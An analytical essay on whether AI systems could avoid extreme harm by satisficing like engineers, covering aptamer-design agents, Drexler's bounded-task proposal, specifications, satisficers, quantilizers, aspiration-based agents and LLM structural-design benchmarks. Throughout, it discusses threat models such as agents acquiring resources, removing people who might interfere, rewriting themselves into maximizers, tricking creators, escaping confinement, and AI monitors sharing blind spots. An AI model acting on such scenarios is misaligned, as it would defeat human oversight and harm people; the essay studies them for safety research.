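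AI systems can replace blind trial with knowledge and feedback in the same way. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (Cutts, Coller and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from Google involving aptamers, short strands of DNA or a similar molecule that bind to a particular target. The traditional method starts with at least 10 trillion random strands and filters them over 8 to 15 rounds. Google's AI agents instead designed about 1,000 strands per round, and laboratory tests showed which ones bound. For thrombin, a protein involved in blood clotting, none of the new designs worked in the first round, 26% worked in the second and 42% in the third. By the third round, picking a working strand took little more than one bit of selection. The agents had done the rest of the selection when designing the strands, using published research and the earlier results.

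The danger of a strong search depends on what besides sound candidates can pass the test. Suppose ten candidates in a trillion pass by exploiting a flaw in the specification, do harm, and score higher than any sound candidate. A maximizer that examines every candidate will choose one of these ten. A satisficer takes the first candidate that passes, so its risk depends on how common sound candidates are.

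| Sound candidates that pass | Chance that the first to pass is harmful |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 50 billion |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 10 in 11 |

Satisficing is excellent protection when sound solutions are common but almost useless when they are rarer than flawed ones, and hard problems are often hard because sound solutions are rare. Engineers have some protection even then, because their drafts are sound much more often than random candidates are. Some formal designs for non-maximizing AI agents rely on the same idea.

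### Searching among designs and acting in the world

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler accepts that AI systems will search hard, and he looks for safety in limiting each system to a particular task. He argues that people can get superhuman abilities from many such systems without building a single agent that pursues goals in the world.

Design engineering is one of his main examples. In the system he sketches, one component talks with people about what they want, and another turns the conversation into technical requirements. The core of the system then generates candidate designs, simulates them, and scores them against the objectives and constraints. Designs that pass further screening and compare well with competing designs may be built.

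A program can try a trillion wing designs in a simulator without changing the world outside the computer, but an agent that tried a trillion ways of making money would change it. The design task is also limited in space, time and cost, so the program gains nothing from effects beyond those limits.

Drexler adds that strong optimization can make a system safer by narrowing what it can do. A race car can't carry a busload of passengers, because room for them would make it slower. Similarly, he argues, if developers penalize the use of computing power, optimization will remove abilities that the task doesn't require, leaving the system's components no spare computing time for planning world domination.

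In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler applies the same pattern to large projects. Several AI systems propose competing plans, people choose among them with advice from other AI systems, and specialized systems, each with a fixed budget and limited authority, carry out the parts. He grants that a system pursuing an unbounded goal would tend to gather resources and protect itself, but he thinks a system that has to finish an assignment on time and within budget has no such tendency.

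If Drexler is right, it hardly matters whether engineers maximize. The systems he describes can maximize fully within a bounded task because their safety comes from the bounds. This lesson differs from Simon's and fits the satellites, trusses and wings better, since engineers optimized all of them.

The line between designing and acting is clearer for some problems than for others. A wing's lift doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it, but the success of a business plan depends on customers, competitors and regulators. A simulator for business plans would therefore have to include people, and some of the highest-scoring plans might work by manipulating them. Carrying out such a plan could do harm even if the AI only wrote it.

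Simulators can also be too inaccurate to guide a search. Cutts and colleagues took 12 scores from existing prediction tools and tested how well each predicted which strands would bind to myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle. Ten did about as well as guessing, or worse. The other two measured how well a strand folds and ignored the protein. The agents therefore had to learn from physical experiments. In the second round, they concentrated on a type of folded strand that turned out to stick to almost anything, and the share of binding strands that bound only to myoglobin fell from 75% to 19%. One of the agents found the cause in the data without human help, and the share recovered to 72% in the next round.

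The loss from that mistake was limited to about ten days and a few thousand dollars because the strands never left the laboratory. A search that requires real-world experiments can still be bounded if the experiments are small and nothing depends on their success.

### Other reasons why engineers avoid extremes

Even where engineers satisfice, something else may explain why their work so rarely does extreme harm, as two cases already described suggest. The satellite engineers maximized working life and still got a reliable design. NASA's managers lost Challenger after accepting seals that had been good enough on earlier flights.

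One alternative explanation is that other people check engineers' work. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) describes a discipline devoted to the long-term risk of equipment failure. Reliability engineers investigate accidents and near misses, estimate risks and plan maintenance, and they have been central to manufacturing since the Second World War. Engineers who design buildings often need a licence, which they can lose, and courts can hold them liable. Drexler notes that laws and institutional rules typically require human oversight in medical research, so oversight is part of the task.

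A commenter on Byrnes's post thinks software will never be highly reliable at scale until its makers accept regulation like that of engineers, doctors and lawyers. Software developers also work to specifications and often stop once their tests pass. If the commenter is right, stopping at good enough doesn't explain the safety record of bridges.

Engineering is also slow. The A380's long certification, for example, gave many people a chance to notice mistakes. Byrnes expects advanced AI systems to make so many decisions, so quickly, that people could not realistically keep track of whether the decisions were good.

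Engineers are also constrained by values they share with everyone else. An engineer asked for the cheapest possible chair doesn't consider stealing the wood. Drexler quotes a draft by Soares in which a superintelligent system tasked with curing cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Human researchers also want to cure cancer, and some devote their lives to it, but they don't kidnap anyone. This is presumably because of their values, not because they would settle for a modest cure.

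Competition can favor extreme designs even when each engineer satisfices. Suppose 100 firms each accept the first chair design that passes a strength test, and customers buy the cheapest. No engineer has maximized anything, but the chair that sells is the cheapest of 100, which amounts to almost seven bits of selection. If the test ignores how long a chair lasts, the winner probably saved money on durability. Harmful extremes do occur where the market rewards them, as in Drexler's examples of foods that stimulate appetite regardless of health and news that spreads regardless of truth.

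Another commenter on Byrnes's post, with long experience of large computer systems, says that each step beyond about 99.9% reliability adds expense and delays development out of proportion to the improvement. The commenter expects AI developers who are serious about safety to lose to those who aren't.

Governments and companies could require reviews of AI systems and hold their developers liable, as they do for bridges. They would find it harder to reproduce the slow pace of engineering, since speed is one reason to use AI. Safety researchers already worry that an AI might not share human values. So an AI could copy engineers' habit of stopping at good enough and still lack much of what makes their work safe.

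### A specification for a bridge and for a business

The argument also assumes that people can write specifications for the work they want from AI. In 2022 Joshua Achiam, who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, urged people worried about AI catastrophe to write an actual specification. He pictured hundreds of pages setting out behaviours and acceptable errors for each area of use. On Twitter in 2021, he had called it a very dumb mistake for them to reject the safety practices of other engineering fields.

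In a 2026 reply, Byrnes, a physicist who worked at an engineering firm for about six years before turning to AI safety, describes what engineers do when a thing really has to work. They know exactly what it should do and under what conditions, and they understand it well enough to calculate its performance from the tolerances of its parts. They then run tests that produce large amounts of data rather than just a pass or fail result, and compare the data with their calculations, since any mismatch can reveal something they have left out.

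At his old firm, a sensor had to report a quantity every so many milliseconds, with noise and drift within stated limits. A bridge designer also knows that the bridge must stand up and not sway more than a certain amount under given traffic and wind.

Byrnes then asks what the specification would be for an AI that founds and runs an innovative company, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have told Bezos how to run a modern cloud computing business, because he and his employees only invented it years later. An AI in the same position would be so valuable because it would do things that nobody has thought of yet, so a detailed specification of the right actions would have to contain those inventions.

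Bridge building is a little more like AI development than Byrnes suggests. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge thought they knew what a bridge must do, but their requirements didn't include resistance to flutter. In 1910, no one could have specified how an aeroplane should respond to its controls. Engineers learned the missing requirements by building things, measuring them and sometimes watching them fail. If AI systems made only mistakes that people could survive and correct, people might learn to write specifications for them in the same way. Byrnes doubts that they will have the chance. People can test an AI safely while it has little power, but the first time AI systems can take power irreversibly, they have to behave well without having been tested in that situation.

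Byrnes objects to specifying only what the AI must not do, such as breaking the law, because a clever AI that follows the letter of the rules will find loopholes however long the list is. If the AI reliably follows their spirit, a single rule against doing bad things would work as well as 300 pages. This shows that a long list doesn't make an AI reliable, but developers can still use a detailed document to settle what they mean by "bad" and to find cases to test. One commenter points out that much of the safety work on systems like ChatGPT already consists of writing a giant specification, which grows as the models become more capable.

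Another commenter recommends the methods of Nancy Leveson, who applies control theory to industrial accidents. Engineers using these methods specify the outcomes they want to avoid and the conditions in which those outcomes could happen, then design the system to stay out of those conditions. If lightning must not strike a device, for instance, the device should never be outdoors in a thunderstorm. The engineers don't have to list everything the device should do, but somebody still has to recognise the dangerous conditions, which is harder when the system invents new actions.

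Byrnes nevertheless thinks AI will need the discipline of high-reliability engineering. He calls its practices "the bare minimum to make the task merely 'very difficult'" instead of hopeless. He supposes the specification would have to describe the AI's motives or disposition rather than its actions, and says he doesn't know how to write or test such a specification. He also thinks no AI company has the ability, culture or time to do this work properly. He agrees with Achiam that engineers have something to teach the field, but directs the criticism at the companies, including OpenAI.

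Several commenters would start with narrower tasks. One suggests making a language model 99.99% reliable against certain kinds of hacking, just as car engineers make brakes reliable without solving every problem that cars cause. Byrnes compares this to engineering a car for a dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres an hour when people will eventually drive it fast in cold rain. He distinguishes reliability, which means doing a specific thing in a familiar situation, from robustness, which means continuing to work when the situation changes. He argues that nobody can infer robustness from reliability without a deep understanding of the system.

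Another commenter proposes limiting what an AI can affect instead of how clever it is. An AI that is superhuman at mathematics can produce proofs for a computer to check, which speeds up research and has little other effect on the world. One that writes software in a sealed test environment is similar. The most capable systems would work only in such settings, and engineers would focus on making sure they couldn't get out. This is close to Drexler's position, and it answers Byrnes's complaint about the rain as long as the systems stay in those settings. But Byrnes sees an enormous financial incentive to build AI that runs companies by itself for years, so the disagreement is partly about whether people would be content with the narrower systems.

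A third suggestion is to rely on having many AI systems. If 99.9% of a company's systems behave well, those systems could monitor the rest, much as engineers build reliable machines from unreliable parts. Suppose a harmful plan has to get past three reviewers who each miss 1% of such plans. If their mistakes are independent, one harmful plan in a million gets through. If the reviewers are copies of one model and all miss the same plans, one in a hundred gets through, and the extra reviewers don't help, just as the extra hangers didn't help at Tacoma.

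For a general-purpose AI, the specification may be impossible to complete even in principle. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that human preferences are too vague and too dependent on context to write out as a mathematical function. Developers have to train the AI on a substitute, so that

$$\text{score} = \text{real value} + \text{error}$$

The effect of strong optimization seems to depend on whether the real value or the error reaches greater extremes. If the real value does, the highest scores mostly belong to good systems, but if the error does, they mostly belong to systems whose scores are too high, and further optimization can make things worse. Mathematicians have proved this only for particular families of distributions. Nobody can check which case applies to a real AI, because that would require a complete description of human preferences, which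 designers lack.

Maier and colleagues recommend limiting optimization, for example by stopping training early to leave a safety margin. But by their own account, nobody can find out in advance where optimization becomes harmful, whereas a workshop can break a few rods to find out where they fail. Like Hansson's defence of safety factors, their recommendation doesn't include a way to decide how large the margin should be.

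### What would have to be true of the AI

For an AI to work as engineers do, training would first have to produce a system that actually stops when its work is good enough. Maier and colleagues argue that training never produces a model that satisfies its stated objective exactly, and an objective that rewards stopping would be no exception. The habit would also have to last as the system became more capable, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt.

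The AI would have to accept a reasonable chance of success rather than keep trying to increase it. It would also have to avoid handing the job to another system that maximizes.

A satisficing AI would also need a safe way to choose among acceptable options. *Aligned AI Needs Slack*, a short forum post, argues that an AI that is indifferent between a great many outcomes has no incentive to trick its creators. A commenter replies that it has no incentive to avoid tricking them either. An AI that values every outcome equally will do whatever its tie-breaking rule selects, so nobody can tell whether the result will be good until someone specifies that rule. Engineers break ties by habit, convenience and familiarity with earlier designs, which usually lead to something ordinary, and an AI's rule would also have to lead to ordinary choices.

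Finally, its developers would have to leave it that way, even if a competitor's system got better results by searching longer.

### The argument that survives

A much weaker argument survives these objections. Engineers show that people can use a powerful search to do difficult, valuable work if the task is limited, they can test the result before relying on it, and a failed test does little damage. An AI can do the same kind of work under the same conditions, whether it maximizes or satisfices within them. Stopping at a good enough solution adds little protection unless sound solutions are common. An AI that designs brackets or strands of DNA can meet the three conditions, but one that founds and runs a company can't, even if its profit target is modest.

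## Formal designs for AI agents that do not maximize

An AI that runs a company can't be confined to a task as narrow as designing a bracket, so some researchers try to make such an agent safe through the rule it uses to choose its actions. To compare their proposals, suppose an agent has 1,000 possible plans, and a person doing the job would be equally likely to choose any of them. The agent gives each plan a different score, from 0.1 to 100 in steps of 0.1. A score above 90 is good enough, so 100 plans pass. The plan that scores 100 would cause a catastrophe that the score doesn't reflect, and the other 999 are harmless.

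A maximizer always chooses the catastrophic plan. People choosing as they normally do would choose it one time in a thousand, but nine times out of ten they would choose a plan that isn't good enough.

### Satisficers

A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected score reaches the threshold. If 100 plans pass and one of them is catastrophic, a satisficer that picks among them at random chooses the catastrophic one 1% of the time. Simon's satisficer takes the first acceptable plan it finds, which gives the same 1% if it examines the plans in random order. But a good planner tends to think of its most promising plans first. It may find the catastrophic plan, which scores 100, before any other, and the definition of a satisficer doesn't require it to keep looking.

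*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) builds the random choice into the agent. Some states of the agent's environment are corrupt, meaning that the agent observes the wrong reward there. The agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold and stays there. For the simple case where the agent can stay in any state, the paper proves that the agent's average loss is close to zero when few states are corrupt. The proof suits environments where visiting a corrupt state does no lasting damage, but an agent that explored the 1,000 plans this way would carry out the catastrophic one while exploring.

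### Would a satisficer remain one?

Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that an agent able to rewrite its own program has an easy way to reach its threshold, which is to turn itself into a maximizer. Writing U for the score and E for its expected value, the argument rests on

$$E[U \text{ if a maximizer acts}] \;\ge\; E[U \text{ if a satisficer acts}]$$

A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected score, which a satisficer doesn't always do. So if a satisficer has a plan that reaches its threshold, it would also reach the threshold by rewriting itself as a maximizer and letting the maximizer make the remaining decisions. This is easier than following the original plan when that plan is complicated and the rewrite is simple.

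The inequality shows that the rewrite is acceptable, but other plans may be acceptable too, so the satisficer might not choose it. A commenter on Armstrong's post described a case in which the rewrite is the only acceptable plan. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, is on a game show. A coin toss decides whether she gets 8 paperclips or goes on to a second round, where the host offers her 9 and, if she refuses, 10. She knows that she would accept the 9, so her expected prize is 8.5, which is below her threshold. If she rewrote herself as a maximizer, she would hold out for 10, and her expected prize would be exactly 9, which meets it.

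Other commenters pointed out that Sally could instead choose a whole strategy before the toss, including refusing the 9, and stick to it. She would then act like a maximizer in this game without becoming one. In an easier game, where several strategies are good enough, she would still choose among them in her usual way. That seems right, and it limits Armstrong's conclusion to agents that satisfice one move at a time or that find the rewrite early in their search. A program that considers simple plans first might well find it early, because "build something that maximizes" is a simple plan.

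The discussion also revealed a flaw in thresholds on an expected score. A satisficer whose threshold is an expected 9 paperclips would accept a gamble with one chance in 10<sup>100</sup> of winning 10<sup>101</sup> paperclips, because the expected prize is 10, even though it would almost certainly win nothing. Capping each outcome's score at 9 before averaging removes this problem.

Yudkowsky draws a related distinction on LessWrong's page about mild optimization. He calls satisficing reflectively consistent, because a satisficer can approve of its own way of choosing, but not reflectively stable, because it can also approve of other ways, including maximizing. Mild optimization would have to be stable. It would also have to apply to any process the agent starts, so an agent that painted one car pink by building a second, ruthless agent would not be acting mildly, even if building it took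 little effort. The second agent does not have to be a separate program. A planner contains many small steps at which taking the top-ranked option is as easy as taking any good one, and a satisficer has no reason to avoid the top-ranked one.

### Agents that want to be certain

An agent with a utility of 1 for meeting the standard and 0 for missing it maximizes its probability of success, like the person who chose the 16-millimetre rod over the 12-millimetre one. It can nearly always raise that probability a little further. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the consequences in his book *Superintelligence*. In the version given by *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's summary of one chapter, an agent's only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it keeps acquiring resources to check the count, because it always prefers becoming more certain to stopping.

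Suppose that, in the example of the 1,000 plans, each of the 99 sound plans that pass has a 95% to 99.9% chance of success. The catastrophic plan has a 99.99% chance because it removes everybody who might interfere. The agent with a utility of 0 or 1 chooses the catastrophic plan every time, as a maximizer would. Lowering the standard from 90 to 50 makes no difference if the catastrophic plan is still the surest way to meet it.

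Structural engineers avoid this by also setting how reliable a structure must be. Köhler's hanging rod needed an average strength of 2.63 times its average load to reach a reliability index (beta) of 3.8, at which point the designer could stop under the code. A designer told to make the same rod as safe as possible would go past a ratio of 4.3, for a beta of 6, and 7.8, for a beta of 8, and would never finish, because beta keeps rising towards 10 without reaching it.

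For an AI, the equivalent is to accept any plan with, say, a 95% chance of success. *A Little Puzzle about Termination*, a forum discussion of agents that keep testing whether they are done, argues that this probably would not help, because the agent can never be fully certain that its chance of success is 95%. But that uncertainty leads to endless checking only if the agent also tries to maximize its certainty about the 95%. An agent that calculates the figure once and acts on it can stop. Yudkowsky makes the stronger objection that the rule permits mild plans but does not exclude extreme ones, since a plan with a 99.999999% chance of success also passes.

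Penalizing the agent for effort would also stop the checking. Suppose the first count of the paperclips is wrong 1% of the time, each recount cuts the error to a tenth, and the penalty for a recount is equivalent to a 0.001% chance of failure. The agent will recount three times and stop. But the penalty covers only what somebody thought to include, and the agent's original measure had the same weakness.

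### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent that limits how far it departs from ordinary behaviour. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the proposal. The agent needs a base distribution, written γ, that gives the probability of each action under some trusted way of choosing, such as how likely a person is to take it. A quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its probability under γ. Apart from an adjustment for an action on the boundary, its probability of choosing action a is

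$$Q(a) = \begin{cases} \gamma(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

No action is therefore more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Let c(a) be the harm done by action a, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides of Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)$$

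The expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm of an action drawn from the base distribution. This bound holds for every possible harm, so designers don't have to know in advance what might go wrong.

With the 1,000 plans, a quantilizer that draws from the top tenth chooses among the same 100 plans as the random satisficer. It picks the catastrophe 1% of the time, which is ten times the rate for ordinary people and the most the bound allows. But if the catastrophic plan is so bizarre that a person would choose it only once in a million times, the quantilizer chooses it at most once in 100,000, while the random satisficer still chooses it 1% of the time. In MIRI's example, an AI told to reduce cancer might do so by making people die of something else first. A quantilizer would hardly ever try this, because people hardly ever do.

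No other rule achieves higher expected utility under the same guarantee. If a rule must keep harm to at most 1/q times the base level no matter which actions are harmful, it can't give any action more than 1/q times its base probability, because that action might be the only harmful one. Expected utility is then highest when the rule gives the best actions as much probability as this limit allows, as a quantilizer does.

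Researchers disagree about whether a quantilizer would stay one. According to MIRI, maximizing is a good way to satisfice but not necessarily a good way to quantilize, and a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer if that would be bizarre under the base distribution. Yudkowsky considers this the key advance of the idea. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues instead that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own method when it improves itself or builds new agents. Both views can be right, because nothing in the definition makes a quantilizer value being one, but the bound limits how often it builds a maximizer, as it does for any other action. If people build one once in a million times, a quantilizer with q at one tenth does so at most once in 100,000. This protection disappears if the base distribution comes from people whose job is to build maximizers.

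### What the bound depends on

*Embedded Agency* raises the problem of where a trusted distribution would come from. A poor choice can make the bound worthless. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizing among the decision rules it analyses, but its quantilizer draws from a uniform distribution over the available outcomes. That distribution gives an outcome no person would aim for the same probability as a familiar one, so it no longer penalizes bizarre outcomes.

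Somebody also has to choose q. Suppose the catastrophe in the example costs 2,000 points that the measure doesn't register.

| Fraction q | Average score on the measure | Average unregistered loss | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copying people) | 50 | 2 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 4 | 71 |
| 0.2 | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 20 | 75 |
| 0.01 | 99.6 | 200 | −100 |

The best value here is 0.2, but the designers see only the second column, which keeps improving as q shrinks. *Embedded Agency* describes the setting as a knob that seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. Finding the best q requires knowing how much hidden harm ordinary plans do. If the catastrophe subtracts 20,000 points instead of 2,000, the quantilizer with q at 0.2 averages −10, which is worse than the 30 from copying people. The engineers who had to set a safety factor without knowing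 the dangers were in the same position.

The bound also counts harms without subtracting unnoticed benefits. Suppose half of all ordinary actions do 1,000 points of good that nobody notices and the other half do 1,000 points of damage. People who act in ordinary ways break even on average. But the top tenth of a quantilizer's ranking may consist entirely of damaging actions, in which case it loses 1,000 points every time. MIRI lists this among the cases that ordinary quantilizers handle badly.

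Repeated use also weakens a quantilizer's safety guarantee. Suppose a disaster happens only if six decisions in a row all come from the top tenth of the options. People choosing ordinarily would cause it once in a million runs, but a quantilizer that draws from the top tenth at every step would cause it every time. The guarantee limits the increase in risk to a factor of ten for each decision, so over six decisions the risk can grow by a factor of a million. Quantilizing once over complete six-step plans would limit the total increase to a factor of ten, so the disaster would happen at most once in 100,000 runs. But the number of complete plans grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and searching them soon takes too long.

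The quantilizer's most serious limit is on tasks that ordinary actions hardly ever solve. The next table uses the same 1,000 plans, with the catastrophe still at the top, but raises the standard so that fewer plans pass. The quantilizer still draws from the top tenth.

| Plans that pass | Satisficer: sound success | Satisficer: catastrophe | Quantilizer: sound success | Quantilizer: catastrophe |
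|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 1% | 99% | 1% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 1% | 1% |

As the task gets harder, the random satisficer keeps succeeding until catastrophe becomes more likely than success. The quantilizer stays as safe as before but mostly fails. Its designers could reduce q to 0.002 in the last row, but then it would behave exactly like the satisficer. For a task that only one ordinary attempt in a trillion solves, q would have to be about one in a trillion, and the bound would allow a trillion times the ordinary level of harm. Yudkowsky raises a version of this problem when he notes that a quantilizer would probably not achieve good long-run outcomes if they are very unlikely as things stand.

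A quantilizer built on experienced engineers' first drafts would need much less selection, because those drafts are often sound. Quantilizers therefore work best on problems that people can already solve fairly often.

### Tests against copying and maximizing

LessWrong's page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. In *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, Carey (2019) nevertheless built approximate quantilizers for three simulated tasks and compared them with programs that copied people and programs that maximized a flawed measure.

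In the first task, a car between two hills had to reach a finish line, but the measure rewarded being far to the right, so the maximizer stayed on the right-hand hill. In the second, a hopping robot had to move forward, but the measure rewarded leaning forward, so the maximizer leaned until it fell over. The third was a pinball game in which a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer was assumed not to want. The quantilizers learned from the best-scoring part of people's recorded attempts. There were 901 recorded attempts for the car, 3,835 for the robot and 380 for pinball.

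The quantilizers' true performance was better than the maximizers' in all three tasks. The quantilizer trained on the top 1% of the robot recordings, about 38 of them, also did substantially better than plain copying, but in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the copier. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, because that was the only task in which the measure could never understate how well a player was doing. Carey's practical quantilizers had only a sample of the base distribution and imitated it imperfectly, which may explain the gap. These results suggest that most of the protection came from staying close to what people do rather than from selecting the best of it.

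The AI industry more often uses a softer limit. When developers train a language model to score well on a measure, they commonly penalize it for drifting away from the model they started with. Marklund and colleagues analyse an agent of this kind, which chooses its probabilities P to

$$\text{maximize} \quad \lambda \, E_P[\text{score}] - D(P \,\|\, P_0)$$

where P<sub>0</sub> is the base distribution, D measures how far P has moved from it, and λ sets how much the score matters. Their proof that the right limit makes an AI useful concerns this agent, and it holds even if designers supply very little information about what they want. It doesn't provide a way to find the right λ, and they acknowledge that a tight limit also restricts how valuable the AI can be.

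The solution gives each plan a probability proportional to its base probability times e<sup>λ·score</sup>. To match the quantilizer in the example, which passes the standard 99% of the time, λ has to be about 0.46 per point. The softly limited agent then chooses the catastrophic plan 4.5% of the time, compared with 1% for the quantilizer. If the flaw in the measure gives the catastrophe a score of 120, the quantilizer's risk stays at 1% because it uses only the ranking. At that score, the softly limited agent chooses the catastrophe more than 99% of the time, because a high enough score outweighs any fixed penalty. Carey makes a similar criticism of methods that add a reward for imitation to the measure.

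### Aspiration-based agents

All these agents still have a score for which higher is better. In the SatisfIA project, Jobst Heitzig and colleagues design agents that have no utility function. The user sets a target, called an aspiration, for some quantity, and in the simplest version the agent has to make the expected total of that quantity equal the target. A satisficer with a threshold of 93 can always take the plan that scores 100, but an agent that must average exactly 93 can't take it every time.

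The agent could still choose the catastrophic plan most of the time, because choosing it with a probability of 93% and the worst plan otherwise also gives an average of 93. SatisfIA warns about an agent asked to restore the pre-industrial climate, as measured by global mean temperature. The agent might choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect, with the odds set so that the average temperature matches the pre-industrial one.

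The project's algorithm therefore looks for intermediate actions. It first calculates the lowest and highest expected totals that the agent can reach from each situation. At each step it selects one action with an expected total at or below the target and another with an expected total at or above it, then chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the target. After each outcome, it moves the target to the same relative position in the new reachable range.

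In one of SatisfIA's examples, an agent goes to buy apples. Public transport gets it to the market two-thirds of the time; otherwise it comes home with none. At the market it can buy three apples or six, so by public transport it can expect between 2 and 4. Suppose the target is 3, halfway along that range. If the agent reaches the market, the range becomes 3 to 6, so the new target is 4.5, again halfway, and the agent tosses a coin between three apples and six. Over many trips it averages two-thirds of 4.5, or 3. The design guarantees only this average, and on any one trip the agent returns with zero, three or six apples.

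*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to several quantities at once, with a range of acceptable combinations. An instruction might be to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. The agent never combines the quantities into one number, much as Simon's and Selten's choosers kept a separate level for each goal. With two quantities, the algorithm uses three reference policies, whose expected results form the corners of a triangle. At each step, it shifts and shrinks the acceptable region to keep it within reach. Dima and colleagues prove that the agent meets any feasible target, provided that suitable reference policies are available and the task can't return to an earlier state. Preparation time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions,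 so the method needs far less computation than searching complete plans.

Armstrong's objection has less force against such an agent. His 2017 post, *Agents that don't become maximisers*, describes agents that maximize a function of the expected score and generally don't turn themselves into ordinary maximizers. If that function peaks at 93, for example, an agent that became a score maximizer would overshoot the peak and do worse by its original function. The agent could still go to great lengths to hit exactly 93, which is one reason to give it a range.

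A maximizing goal usually leaves one best policy, while many policies can meet a target. SatisfIA's researchers want to use this freedom to improve safety, and suggest preferring actions that keep the expected result close to the target, change the environment little, or avoid giving the agent the power to alter the world drastically. In the example, requiring each plan's own score to be between 90 and 95 leaves 50 plans and excludes the catastrophe, but only because the catastrophe scores 100. If it scored 93, only the other criteria could exclude it. Those criteria can also become objectives themselves. Yudkowsky warns that an agent trying as hard as possible to reduce its impact would tend to exploit any flaw in how its designers measured impact.

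In a research agenda posted on LessWrong in December 2025, Roland Pihlakas proposes training AIs on utility functions with diminishing returns, following the principle of homeostasis, by which a body keeps its temperature near a set point. A set point at 93 would help with the 1,000 plans, but diminishing returns alone wouldn't, since the plan that scores 100 would still rank first.

SatisfIA's guarantee depends on the assumption that the agent's model correctly predicts the consequences of actions. The project's researchers also insist that people write the decision rule by hand, because a rule learned in training might maximize something. This excludes any agent that is a single large neural network, so the proofs don't apply to a language model that has merely learned to aim for a target.

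## How AI agents treat constraints and margins in design tasks

Researchers now ask language models to design things. There are no proofs of how the models handle a specification, so researchers can find out only by experiment.

Language models did badly at design in 2025. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li et al., 2025) introduced EngDesign, a set of 101 design tasks from nine fields, including robotics, control systems and structures. Models had to submit each design without seeing how it performed, and a simulator or similar program then tested it. The best model, OpenAI's o3, met every requirement in 34% of its attempts. No model solved any of the five analog circuit tasks.

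Models have improved a great deal since then. Researchers have also connected them to simulators, so the models can correct a design before submitting it. Studies from 2026 report success rates as high as 99%, though on different tasks, so the figures don't measure how much of the progress came from better models.

### Buildings that have to pass a physics engine

In "vibe coding", programmers accept whatever code a model writes as long as it runs. *Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines what would happen if AI agents designed the concrete structures of whole buildings and the test was whether the building stands. An agent receives a description, sketch or photographs of the building's shape, and a site that determines which country's design code applies. It chooses the column sizes, the number of walls and cores (stiff concrete shafts that usually hold the lifts and stairs),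 and a few other features.

A physics engine, which is a program that calculates how the structure responds to loads, then compares each result with the code's limit. For a quantity that must stay below its limit, the margin is

$$\text{margin} = \frac{\text{limit} - \text{calculated value}}{\text{limit}}$$

If a storey may lean by 6 millimetres and the engine calculates 5.7, the margin is 0.05, or 5% of the limit. A design passes if its smallest margin is at least zero, and the stated ideal is the passing design that uses the least concrete. Because nobody lives in the buildings that fail, a powerful search seems safe for this kind of task.

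In PE-Loop, Jiang and colleagues' own agent, a language model first decides whether the building should have a core or extra walls. An ordinary program then looks for the thinnest columns that pass, choosing from 45 sizes between 30 centimetres and 2.5 metres. It tests the thickest first and, if that passes, keeps halving the range. If even the thickest columns fail, the language model is given the limits the design broke and proposes one change, such as adding a core, and the program searches again. After three changes or 15 calculations without success, the agent has to report that it found no passing design and, unlike Simon's chooser, can't lower the standard.

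PE-Loop therefore satisfices when it chooses a layout and optimizes when it sizes the columns. It keeps the first layout that can pass, much as the electronics engineers kept their first workable concept, and then trims the columns until the next size down would fail. For a 1.2-metre column, the next size down has only 8% less concrete. The search uses only the sign of each margin, so margins of 0.001 and 0.3 count the same.

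Jiang and colleagues then tested the finished designs with three checks they had withheld from the search. One simulates a recorded earthquake, scaled to suit the site, and another simulates gusting wind. The third, from the Chinese codes, requires a beam's clear span between two columns to be at least four times its depth. The main test used 130 buildings that need an added core or wall, with three attempts at each. The table gives PE-Loop's results with four language models, as percentages of all 390 attempts.

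| Language model | Passed the search's checks | Also passed earthquake | Also passed wind | Also passed beam rule | Passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 91% | 61% | 70% | 46% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 83% | 62% | 71% | 43% | 28% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 77% | 58% | 69% | 35% | 24% |
| GLM 5.2 Fast | 77% | 59% | 67% | 40% | 27% |

With DeepSeek's model, a third of the designs that passed the search's checks failed the earthquake test, almost a quarter failed the wind test, and half broke the beam rule. A building that fails the earthquake or wind test sways too much but is far from collapsing. But these tests use the same physical model as the search, so they wouldn't reveal an error in that model.

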